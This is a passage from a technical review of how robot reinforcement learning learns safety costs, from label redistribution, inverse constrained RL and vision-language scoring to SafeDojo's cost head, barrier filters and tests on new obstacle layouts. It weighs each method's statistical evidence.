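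This sum is correct however inaccurate the network is. Gelo and colleagues use that fact to prove that the new costs leave the set of acceptable policies unchanged, as long as the costs are added without discounting. The proof doesn't establish whether the costs are assigned to the right steps. Because the sum is correct, a near miss adds nothing to a run's total. The prediction rises as the arm nears the carton and falls once it has passed, so the later steps get negative costs that cancel the earlier positive ones.

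In tests on the driving simulator and the arm, redistribution cut violations by roughly a factor of five. One comparison method used the raw stop label, and another used a classifier that predicted whether a step belonged to any unsafe run and whether it was the stopping point. Gelo and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of reward, but they had too few training runs to rule out a moderate one.

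They also corrupted the labels in the driving simulator. In one test they moved each stop signal by up to 15 steps in either direction, and in another they reversed the verdict on 20% of the runs. Violations rose less with redistribution than with either alternative. The evidence is a chart from three training runs, without the numbers, so it supports the ranking of the methods more than the size of the difference. Random shifts are also easier to handle than consistent errors, because more recordings can average them out. A supervisor who always presses the button late, or never notices spills, makes the same mistake in every run.

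Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds statistical warning signs rather than causes. If the arm happened to hold the bowl by its left rim in most of the runs that ended badly, the method would assign a cost to that grip even if it was harmless.

### What experts avoid

An expert's behaviour can reveal a constraint even if nobody labels any step as unsafe. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can cross a river by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but a lion lives on it, which the simulator doesn't include. The expert takes the upper bridge even though it earns less reward, so an agent that knows the reward can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

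The method trains a network $\zeta_\theta$ to give the probability that a step is allowed, and the cost is $1-\zeta_\theta$. Training maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\Big]-\log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Here $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ are the expert's runs, $r(\tau)$ is the reward of a run, and $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities for the run's steps. $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert prefers higher rewards. The integral sums over the runs that the constraint still allows, giving more weight to those with higher reward. The objective therefore rises when the network rules out a high-reward run that the expert never took.

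Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case with two paths, where the shorter earns a reward of 10 and the longer earns 9. With $\beta = 1$ and no constraint, the expert has a 27% chance of taking the longer path under the model. The chance of the expert taking it 20 times in a row is then about 4 in a trillion, compared with 1 if the shorter path is forbidden.

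Summing over every possible run of a robot is infeasible, so Anwar and colleagues alternate between training a policy under the current constraint and updating $\zeta_\theta$, raising it on the expert's steps and lowering it on the policy's, until the policy behaves like the expert. In one test, an agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. An agent trained on reward alone moved back and forth on one tile, while an agent trained with the inferred constraint matched an expert that drove full laps.

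Demonstrations don't show which constraint the expert had in mind. In the two-path case, the network could forbid one spot on the shorter path, all of that path, or every place the expert didn't visit. All three make the demonstrations equally likely. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the objective that favours forbidding as little as possible.

That preference can make the network miss hazards. Suppose a third path earns a reward of only 2 and has a pit in it. The model already predicts that the expert will take that path less than once in a thousand runs, so forbidding it barely improves the fit to the demonstrations, and the network is likely to leave it open. The expert may know about the pit, but the demonstrations contain evidence only of hazards that a reward-seeking agent would otherwise run into. If the next task puts a large reward beyond the pit, the agent will get no penalty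 for entering it.

A learned penalty, unlike a learned constraint, can stop working when the rewards change. In the two-path case, a penalty of 1.5 on the shorter path lowers its value to 8.5 and makes the longer path the better choice. But if the longer path earns only 8 in the next task, the agent goes back to the shorter one. Liu and colleagues argue for constraints for this reason, since a constraint rules out the shorter path whatever the rewards are.

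The opposite way to resolve the ambiguity is to trust only what the demonstrations cover. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this without knowing what each expert was trying to achieve. It describes each expert by average totals of chosen features. One safe operator might average 2 seconds near the carton and 8 sharp turns per run, and another 6 seconds and 2 turns. If every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features, a policy that averages 4 seconds and 5 turns must also be safe, because each of its costs is halfway between the two operators' costs, which are both acceptable. A policy that averages 7 seconds and 8 turns falls outside the range, and some constraint consistent with both operators would forbid it.

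Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies would be safe under every constraint that fits the demonstrations. This approach causes false alarms, whereas the smallest constraint causes misses, but more varied demonstrations reduce the false alarms. An engineer still has to choose the features, and the guarantee doesn't cover spilling if neither feature reflects it.

Most of these methods store the constraint in a network that nobody can read. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses a decision tree instead. The tree learns from expert data alone and marks out the regions where that data lies. It gives a logical formula, which for the arm might be "more than 4 cm from the carton, or slower than 5 cm/s". An engineer can check this formula line by line, like a hand-written safety function. The method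 still can't distinguish places the expert avoided because of danger from places the expert had no reason to visit. It also needs features that people can interpret, and raw camera pixels don't provide them.

### Scores from a vision-language model

A network that already understands pictures can supply some of the judgment. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, combine such a network with one safety verdict per run. For their navigation robots, a vision-language model looks at each camera frame and scores five separate questions from 0 to 1:

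| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot moving toward an obstacle? | 4 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle? | 5 |
| How much of the obstacle is hidden from view? | 2 |
| How much room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |

The weighted sum, $\rho$, ranges from 0 to 19 and is higher for more dangerous frames. Tayal and Nambi turn it into a margin by copying each run's verdict onto all its frames, as RLSF does, and fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $\sigma(a\rho+b)$ predicts the verdict. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number into a probability. The margin is $-(a\rho+b)$, which is positive for safe frames. For example, if $a=0.5$ and $b=-4$, a frame with a sum of 2 has a margin of +3, and one with a sum of 10 has a margin of −1.

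When $a$ is positive, the fit can shift and stretch the scores but can't change their order, so the vision-language model alone determines which frames count as more dangerous. It ranks frames poorly just before contact, where accuracy matters most. Tayal and Nambi tested it on 160 robot positions, focusing on these hard cases, and its AUROC with the five questions was 0.512, barely better than guessing. They then showed a larger model pairs of frames that the scores had put in the wrong order and asked it to propose new questions. Adding two questions, about overlap with the obstacle and closeness to its edge, raised the AUROC to 0.608. A smaller scoring model gave the same answer to every question on a given frame and scored 0.500.

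Even so, the margins were useful for training. Tayal and Nambi compared them with a plain collision label and kept the rest of the method the same. Success here means reaching the goal without a violation, and cost is the average total per run.

| Task | Success, collision label | Success, scored frames | Cost, collision label | Cost, scored frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a walled arena | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
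| Home robot, navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Home robot, fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The scored frames were better on both measures only in home navigation. In the arena and with the arm, they produced more successful runs but also more than twice the total cost, so the failures must have been more severe. Tayal and Nambi argue that the collision label doesn't show degrees of danger away from the obstacle, which makes the robot avoid too much. That fits the results for the arena and the arm, but not for the fetching task, where the collision label had the higher success rate.

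Another test compared two sources of the cost on a simple simulated car seen from above. When the cost came from the true distance to the obstacle, the car succeeded in 38% of runs at a cost of 1.13. When it came from scored frames, the car succeeded in 32% at a cost of 1.30. These differences are similar to or smaller than the variation between training runs. This is an easy case because the obstacle is always fully visible from above, so the result doesn't tell us much about harder scenes such as a cluttered kitchen.

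### Accidents that never happen

All these sources except expert demonstrations depend on recordings of things going wrong, which for a real robot means real damage. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presented ReQueST, an early method that avoids this. ReQueST trains a model of the environment and uses it to generate runs for a person to label, so the person can label a crash that has never occurred. It searches for runs that its current predictor scores very high or very low, runs unlike earlier ones, and runs on which several copies of the predictor disagree. ReQueST combines task success and safety in a single reward score, so it does not produce a separate cost.

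*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested this method with human contractors instead of scripted feedback. The contractors recorded safe behaviour in a three-dimensional game world to train the environment model, then judged the runs that the model generated. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. The generated footage is the weak point, because a model trained only on safe recordings has no examples of the carton falling over, and people can't label a spill if the model fails to generate it.

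### Paired comparisons of text

Language models need a cost for answers instead of arm movements, and here people supply most of the labels. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had people compare two answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. People also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The harmlessness labels train a cost model $C$ with the loss

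$$L = -\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_w C_w)-\log\sigma(s_l C_l),$$

where $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful answer and $C_l$ is the cost of the other. The sign $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one.

The first term ranks the two answers by cost. It can't be used alone to set a cost budget, because adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If an unsafe answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, both costs are on the correct side of zero and the loss is 0.49.

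The comparison term and the safety-label term conflict when both answers are safe. Suppose both have a cost of −1. The comparison pushes the slightly worse answer's cost up with a strength of 0.50, while its "safe" label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.27. The cost moves toward the unsafe side only because the other answer was safer.

The same problem occurs when training the language model with the learned cost. Suppose people marked both a frank answer and a guarded one as safe, but the frank answer has a cost of −1 and the guarded one has a cost of −3. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the frank answer is preferred only if its helpfulness score is at least 2 points higher, so training penalizes the model for an answer that nobody considered unsafe. A contact rule for the arm doesn't have this effect, because it assigns a cost of exactly 0 to every step without contact.

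## The per-step cost head: inputs, output and training

The network that learns from the labels can be small. In *SafeDojo*, the cost head has only 1 million parameters and trains on a single GPU, while the robot policy has 7 billion parameters and the world model has 14 billion. The cost head can be this small because it takes the world model's latents as input and doesn't have to learn to process images from scratch.

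### One latent and one chunk in, eight probabilities out

The head scores a chunk of eight commands before the world model predicts their outcome. It has two inputs. One is the current latent, an array with 48 channels, two time slots and a 16-by-16 grid, or 24,576 numbers in all. The other is the chunk itself, which has 56 numbers. In outline, the calculation is:

```
scene  = convolutional_encoder(latent)    # 24,576 numbers -> 384
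action = action_encoder(chunk)            # 56 numbers -> 256
logits = small_network(scene, action)     # -> 8 numbers
p      = sigmoid(logits)                  # -> 8 contact probabilities
```

The last line applies the σ function from earlier. If a chunk swings the arm toward the carton, the eight outputs might be 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.10, 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80. At 20 commands a second, the likely contact on the fifth step is about a quarter of a second away, while a check for current contact would still return 0. The head has no output for the ninth step, so it would miss a collision there.

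The inputs don't include the written instruction or the positions of objects, so the head has to recognise obstacles by their appearance. This could cause errors if a milk carton is an obstacle in one task and the object to pick up in another.

A separate 86-million-parameter network estimates the reward. It takes each frame that the world model predicts and outputs the probability that the task is complete. The reward therefore depends on the predicted outcome of a chunk, whereas the cost depends on the situation before the chunk and on the commands.

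Prediction errors can still reach the cost head. During policy training the arm moves only inside the world model, so from the second chunk onward the "current" latent is itself a prediction. *SafeDojo* freezes the world model's starting frames in 5% of training examples to make the model more robust to its own prediction errors.

### Training on runs that collide half the time

SafeLIBERO has four groups of four tasks. The tasks vary in where the object starts, where it has to go, or which object it is, and the fourth group requires two placements in a row. For each group, *SafeDojo* uses 1,500 simulated runs, 750 of them with a collision, and trains one head for all four tasks. The version for real robots adds 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so all the examples of collisions come from simulation.

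The loss is the cross-entropy introduced earlier, with a mask for missing steps:

$$L = -\sum_{h=1}^{8} m_h\big[\,y_h\log p_h+(1-y_h)\log(1-p_h)\,\big].$$

Here $y_h$ is 1 if the robot touched an obstacle at step $h$, $p_h$ is the predicted probability, and $m_h$ is 1 if the step has a valid label and 0 otherwise. Suppose a run ends five steps into its last chunk, with the gripper pressing on the carton at steps 4 and 5. Steps 6 to 8 never happened, so $m_h$ is 0 for them. If the loss counted them as safe, the head would learn to predict that contact stops by itself. Predictions of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.90 for the five real steps give a loss of 0.67, more than half of which comes from the 0.70 at step 4.

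*SafeDojo* holds out a fifth of the runs for testing and keeps all chunks from one run on the same side of the split. Neighbouring chunks show almost the same scene, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the test examples in the training data, and the score would partly measure memorization.

On held-out data, the head's AUROC was 0.97 for tasks that vary the starting position, 0.95 for those that vary the destination, 0.93 for those that vary the object and 0.91 for the long tasks. These tests used latents generated by the world model, as in policy training, so they are more convincing than tests on clean recordings. But they pool steps from many scenes, and the runs come from the same tasks as the training data. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the head works in unfamiliar layouts or can pick the safer of two chunks in the same scene.

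### Latents, actions and predicted futures

An earlier design predicted cost from the latent alone. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, added a cost predictor to DreamerV2, an agent that learns to play video games inside its own world model. The predictor's target was 0 in safe states and a constant $C$ in unsafe ones, such as a frame in which the player's weapon overheats. Because the predictor had no action input, the program judged a plan by predicting the latents it would lead to and then scoring each one.

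Before each move, the program predicted 512 futures of 15 steps under the current policy, and two safety critics extended the estimate to 30 steps. If fewer than 99% of the futures looked safe, a backup policy trained only to reduce cost took over. Violations during training fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in one game and from 15,697 to 4,889 in another. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results are evidence that a latent-only predictor can work, but they don't reliably measure how much it helps.

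A latent-only head can't compare two actions in the same state unless the world model predicts the outcome of each, which is slow with a large world model. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues timed both approaches for a robot arm in their work on latent barrier functions. Predicting the next latent and then scoring it took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidate actions, and the GPU ran out of memory at 50. A safety critic that took the current latent and the action directly scored 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. A head that takes the chunk as input has the same speed advantage when used as a filter on a moving robot.

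*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses the extra computation to predict latents half a second, one second and two seconds ahead for each of 16 candidate chunks. A head then uses these predictions to estimate the chances that the robot will collide, get stuck or fail the task. On simulated tabletop tasks, its AUROC for collisions was 0.88. A version without the action input reached 0.84, so most of the score did not depend on knowing what the arm was about to do. A predictor that used a single frame reached 0.71.

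Zhong and colleagues also report that the full version missed 14% of collisions and the version without actions missed 20%. They set each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions in validation data, so any method should miss about 10% in similar test data, but the reported miss rates range from 14% to 88%. This makes the miss rates hard to interpret, so AUROC is the safer comparison here.

*SafeDojo* compared three kinds of input on one task, in which the arm picks up a bowl from between a small dish and a plate. "Safe success" means completing the task without touching an obstacle.

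| Input | Task success | Safe success | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current latent and chunk (default) | 60% | 48% | 203 |
| Predicted future only | 52% | 36% | 217 |
| Current latent, chunk and predicted future | 58% | 50% | 216 |

Adding the predicted future to the default input raised safe success by only 2 points, and the arm took longer. The drop to 36% is larger but could be due to chance. Even with 100 runs per setting, two equally good policies would differ by 12 points or more about 9% of the time. The test also changed the reward input along with the cost input, so some of the drop may come from worse reward estimates.

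There is good reason to expect little from predicted frames, because the world model computes them from the current latent, the chunk and the instruction, so they contain no new observation of the scene. They may present the same information in a more useful form, since the world model has learned from far more video than the head has, but they also add errors. *SafeDojo*'s predicted frames differ from the real ones by roughly 6 to 8% of the full brightness range at a typical pixel, and the gap between brushing the carton and missing it may be only a few pixels wide. If the arm hides the point of contact, even a perfect picture may not show whether it touched the carton, while the commands would still show that the gripper was moving toward it.

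### A parabola for each part of the action

A head can also have a form that makes it easy to correct the policy's actions. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built one for policies that adapt to a new task without changing their weights. Such a policy takes its own history of actions, rewards and costs as input and compresses it into an internal vector $u$. The head is a single linear layer on top of $u$. For continuous actions, it predicts the immediate cost as

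$$\hat c(u,A)=b(u)+\sum_d\Big(g_d(u)\,A_d+\tfrac12\kappa_d(u)\,A_d^2\Big),\qquad \kappa_d\ge 0,$$

where $A_d$ is the $d$-th number in the action, and $b$, $g_d$ and $\kappa_d$ are the head's outputs. The cost is thus a parabola in each dimension, or a straight line if $\kappa_d=0$. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the cost that actually followed. Kwon and colleagues block that loss from changing the rest of the policy.

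The policy draws each part of its action from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The method multiplies this curve by $e^{-\lambda\hat c}$, which makes costly actions less likely. Because the cost is quadratic, the result is another bell curve, with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\mu/v-\lambda g}{1/v+\lambda\kappa},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1/v+\lambda\kappa}.$$

Suppose the policy's forward command has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25, and the head outputs $g=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$. With $\lambda=2$, the new mean is 0.5 and the new variance is 0.17, so the robot's forward command is smaller on average and varies less. $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that the program updates after each episode, so the correction needs no retraining.

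The formula also restricts what the head can represent. If the carton stands straight ahead, steering left or right is safe and going straight is not. A parabola with $\kappa_d\ge0$ can't have a hump in the middle, so the head can't score "straight" as worse than both "left" and "right". It also can't represent a danger that comes only from a combination, such as moving forward while the gripper is low, because it scores each dimension separately. The head is trained only on actions that the demonstrating program took, so its costs for other actions are extrapolations.

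Kwon and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments. In all five, it had a lower average cost than the same kind of policy without a cost head, but it earned less reward in four. With a simulated four-legged robot, 36% of episodes went over budget without the head and 18% with it. The share was 21% with $\lambda$ fixed at 0, when the head has no effect on the actions. Since the head's loss doesn't change the policy either, most of the robot's improvement probably reflects variation between training runs rather than the head.

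### Contact probability or graded margin

A head that predicts the probability of contact can give less warning of near misses as it becomes more accurate. Its output is far from both 0 and 1 only when it can't reliably distinguish chunks that end in contact from those that don't. For example, if chunks that look alike end in contact 30% of the time, the correct output is 0.3. If the head can distinguish them exactly, its outputs are all close to 0 or 1, and a chunk that clears the carton by 1 cm gets about the same score as one that clears it by 30 cm.

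This is a serious problem for a barrier filter. The filters of Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues use a safety value $V$, which they compute from a margin $\ell$:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows state $s$ after action $a$. The value is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For an arm that can stop instantly, it equals the present margin.

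Suppose the filter requires each step to keep at least 90% of the value. If the margin is the distance to the carton, moving from 10 cm to 8 cm keeps only 80%, so the filter slows the arm. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels outputs about +1 at both distances, so the filter allows the move and every later one until the next step would cause contact. If the arm needs time to brake, the value drops just as abruptly but earlier, at the point where the arm can no longer stop before contact.

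Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a limit on how steep the value can be. Let $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ be the steepest slopes of the margin and the value, let $L_f$ be the most that one step can stretch the gap between two nearby states, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. If $\gamma L_f<1$, then

$$L_V\le L_\ell\cdot\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}.$$

They conclude that a smooth value requires a smooth margin. The inequality shows only that a smooth margin is enough, not that it is necessary, so the argument that classifiers cause trouble rests on their examples and experiments. The condition is also hard to meet, because with $\gamma=0.95$ one step may stretch the gap between nearby states by at most about 5%, and a bag that tips over could easily exceed that.

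Their remedy uses the same yes-or-no labels but a different loss:

$$\lambda_1\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\ell]\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\Big[\big(\|\nabla\ell(\hat z)\|-\beta\big)^2\Big]+\lambda_3 L_{\text{sign}} .$$

The first term lowers the margin of failed latents and raises that of safe ones. The second pulls the margin's slope toward a chosen value $\beta$ at points $\hat z$ on straight lines between safe and failed latents, so that the margin falls steadily from the safe end to the failed end. The sign loss pushes the margin above zero for safe latents and below zero for failed ones. $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are fixed weights.

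In a test with a simulated car, this reduced the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, with about the same accuracy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues then compared a barrier filter with one that switches to a safe policy. The barrier filter's corrections were 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the smooth margin, but only 13% smaller with the ordinary classifier.

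On the real arm with the open bag, the barrier filter prevented every spill with both the smooth margin and the ordinary classifier, but only the smooth margin produced the gain in task success reported earlier. With the ordinary classifier, the arm lifted the bag no more often than with the switching filter. The classifier's late warning reduced task success, presumably because a filter that intervenes at the last moment has few useful actions left.

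The loss keeps the margin's slope steady in latent space, where a small change could correspond to a large tilt of the bag or to a change in the lighting. A smooth margin therefore doesn't necessarily measure closeness to danger. To learn that, the network would need labels that record degrees of danger.

A cost score that changes abruptly causes less trouble in *SafeDojo*, because its training compares the total scores of whole runs and doesn't use the cost's gradient. The probabilities must still be calibrated, because *SafeDojo* averages them and compares the average with a budget. AUROC can't detect if they are all too high or too low by the same factor, because it measures only their ranking, which stays the same if every probability is halved.

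Zhong and colleagues improved calibration with almost no change in ranking. When they added a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, the average gap between predicted and observed collision rates fell from 14 percentage points to 4, while AUROC, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.87 to 0.88. *SafeDojo* tests only ranking. Its cost head learned from data in which half the runs collide, so it may overestimate the danger once the policy collides less often.

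### The sixteen riskiest steps

A run inside *SafeDojo*'s world model can last 240 steps, or 512 for the long tasks, and each step has its own contact probability. The cost of the run is the mean of the 16 highest:

$$c=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{\text{16 highest}}p_t .$$

Sixteen steps are two chunks, or 0.8 seconds of motion, and they don't have to be consecutive. The table compares this rule with two alternatives for a 240-step run in which every step not mentioned has a probability of 0.01.

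| Risky part of the run | Highest step | Mean of the top 16 | Mean of all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| Sixteen steps at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| Sixteen steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.069 |

Averaging the predicted cost over all steps dilutes even a long push against the carton, and the average would fall further if the arm took more time. Using only the highest step avoids this, but a single false alarm could then determine the result. Averaging the 16 highest steps is a compromise that gives long contacts more weight than short ones. One nearly certain touch produces a cost of 0.066, well under the budget of 0.2, while 16 steps with weak signs of contact produce 0.25, which exceeds it.

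Short touches are common in at least one SafeLIBERO task, putting a milk carton in a basket. *SafeDojo*'s starting policy, trained only by imitation, collided in 38% of runs on this task but averaged only 1.06 contact steps per run, or about 2.8 per colliding run. If the head gave three contact steps a probability of 1 and all other steps 0, the run's cost would be 3/16, or about 0.19. Even if every run in a group touched the obstacle this way, the group would stay within the budget.

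Goodall and Belardinelli instead add up the predicted costs and compare the total with 97% of the cost of one violation. Under their rule, one step at 0.90 of the full cost and fourteen at 0.01 would count as a violation, but so would fifteen steps at 0.07 with no real danger in any of them. Adding up the costs catches brief contacts but causes more false alarms, so the head must score safe steps very close to zero.

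### From run costs to policy updates

*SafeDojo* trains the policy with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each run against others from the same starting scene and therefore needs no critic. The policy makes 16 attempts inside the world model. Each attempt gets a reward $r_i$, the average of its per-step success probabilities, and a cost $c_i$. The program combines them into

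$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\lambda\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the group averages, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The update makes the actions in runs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those in runs with a negative $A_i$ less likely. It also limits how much the probabilities can change at once.

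Take a group of only four runs, with $\lambda=0.2$:

| Run | Reward | Cost | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the bowl, brushes the carton | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.8 |
| Places the bowl, stays clear | 0.50 | 0.10 | +1.2 |
| Slow, brushes the carton | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.2 |
| Slow, stays clear | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.8 |

Training still encourages the first run, though less than the second. If the costs had been 0.03 and 0.01, every $A_i$ would be unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The absolute size of the cost affects only the multiplier.

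*SafeDojo* measured each part's contribution by removing one at a time on the bowl task, with the multiplier starting at 0.3. Safe success fell from 48% to 38% without the cost head and to 3% without the task reward. With a fixed multiplier, overall task success rose from 60% to 68%, but safe success fell to 46% because the policy had more collisions.

The 10-point drop is weak evidence that the head helps, because even with 100 runs per setting, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The multiplier's starting value mattered at least as much. Safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, 48% with 0.3 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and an average cost 0.1 over budget raises the multiplier by 0.005 per update, so there is little time to correct a poor starting value.

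Removing the head also compares a learned cost with no cost at all, rather than with the contact check that supplied the labels.

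## States and layouts not seen in training

A learned cost predictor can face three kinds of change from its training. The first is a new state in a familiar scene, such as a robot arm reaching past a milk carton in its usual place along a path that no training run took. A network can often handle this by interpolating between similar examples. The second is a new layout or object, such as the carton in a different place or a glass jar instead of the carton. This is harder, because the network must have learned that contact matters wherever the obstacle is. The third is a different robot or task, and a new robot may not even produce the same inputs.

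### New states in a familiar scene

Nakamura and colleagues tested new states with a simulated car that drives at 1 m/s around an obstacle of radius 0.5 m. The car can go straight or turn at a fixed rate, in a circle of radius 0.8 m. By geometry, a car heading straight for the obstacle must start turning at least 52 cm from the obstacle's edge. A car 40 cm away still has a positive margin but can no longer avoid hitting it.

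Nakamura and colleagues' filter, LatentSafe, learned such limits from camera images and the car's heading, using 2,000 runs of random driving. A second filter was trained the same way but received the car's exact position and the exact obstacle rule. They tested both filters from 250 starting states in which a perfect driver could stay safe. LatentSafe kept the car safe when it started in 240 of them, and the second filter did so in 246. LatentSafe was therefore slightly worse at steering away from danger, even though its monitor had missed fewer unsafe states, as described earlier.

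*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in a larger arena with continuous steering. The filter with exact positions kept 96.0% of starts safe and the image-based filter kept 90.8%, a gap of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 in the earlier test. Both tests are easy because random driving covers a small arena densely, so most new states are similar to states in the data.

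When the training data is incomplete, the predictor's errors depend on what is missing. LatentSafe raised false alarms when its world model had never seen a right turn. Its value function scores a state by the best available action, so leaving out an escape route can only lower the score. If a hazard is missing instead, the world model can't predict the accident, and reckless actions are scored as safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the training data must therefore include some failures.

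### Coverage while the agent is still learning

An agent that learns to predict cost from its own experience has seen few states at first. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of this for a simulated four-legged robot in a C-shaped maze, where any position too close to a wall has a cost of 1. After training on the robot's first 30,000 steps, which were random and equal to 60 full-length runs, the cost model recognised 20 to 30% of the hazardous positions. It needed about 500,000 steps, or 1,000 full-length runs, to become competent.

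The first figure is rough because it comes from a heat map of a single maze, dated only to the first 80,000 steps. Gorbov and colleagues also tracked the model's accuracy on data from random exploration, which may cover different places from those a trained robot visits. Still, the distance rule that defines the cost in this maze would have covered every hazardous position from the first step.

Despite the slow start, the trained robot reached the goal in 88% of runs, with an average cost of 15.2, below the limit of 25. However, it had to enter hazardous positions to get its labels, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so with a real robot near people.

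### New obstacle layouts

SafeLIBERO provides a test of new layouts. In Level I the obstacles stand close to the object the arm has to pick up. In Level II they are farther from it, along the route the arm would normally take. *SafeDojo* trained on Level I only and tested on both, alongside several other methods that started from the same imitation-trained policy:

- AEGIS, the hand-written barrier filter described earlier, corrects the policy's actions during the run.
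- SafeVLA trains the policy under a cost constraint in the simulator itself, without a world model or a learned cost.
- WMPO and WoVR train the policy inside a world model but have no safety cost.

The table gives the share of runs that completed the task, the share that completed it without a collision, and the share that had no collision, whether or not the arm completed the task. The last share is an average of the 16 per-task results.

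| Method | Level I: task success | Level I: safe success | Level I: no collision | Level II: task success | Level II: safe success | Level II: no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 52.1% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% | 88.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 55.8% | 46.1% | 68.3% |
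| WoVR | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.5% | 50.1% | 44.0% | 74.3% |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 57.0% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

Level II is new but not harder overall, since even the imitation policy collides less often there. Each method should therefore be judged by its gain over imitation. For *SafeDojo*, the gain in safe success fell from 14.3 points on Level I to 6.2 on Level II, and the gain in collision-free runs fell from 8.9 points to 3.1. The percentages imply 50 runs per task, or 800 per level. With that many runs, chance would produce a gap of at least 3.1 points about 16% of the time.

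SafeVLA's gain in safe success was nearly the same on both levels, at 6.0 points on Level I and 6.1 on Level II. Its Level II result differs from *SafeDojo*'s by one run out of 800.

One task also changed, from opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside in Level I to putting cream cheese in a bowl in Level II. Without that task, *SafeDojo*'s gain falls more steeply, from 15.5 points in Level I to 5.9 in Level II.

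Results on some tasks changed more between Level I and Level II than the averages did. On the four tasks that vary the object, *SafeDojo*'s safe success rate was 23 points higher than the imitation policy's on Level I and 2 points lower on Level II. In another task, the arm puts two mugs on two plates. The imitation policy and *SafeDojo* both avoided collisions in 90% of Level I runs. On Level II, the imitation policy avoided them in 42% of runs and *SafeDojo* in 32%. SafeVLA fell from 94% to 36%. AEGIS fell only from 98% to 82%, but it completed the task in 4% of runs on each level.

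### What the comparison can't separate

The shrinking gain could come from the cost head, the world model or the policy. *SafeDojo* doesn't report the head's accuracy on Level II, and the AUROC figures given earlier come from held-out runs of the training data. The head shapes the policy only during training, and the policy acts alone in the test.

The comparison with SafeVLA is also confounded, because SafeVLA used the simulator instead of a world model and had far more accidents to learn from. Its policy for the tasks that vary the starting position had 4,282 unsafe runs, while *SafeDojo* used 750 for the same group. *SafeDojo* also trains a separate policy for each task, which may make each policy more dependent on the Level I layouts.

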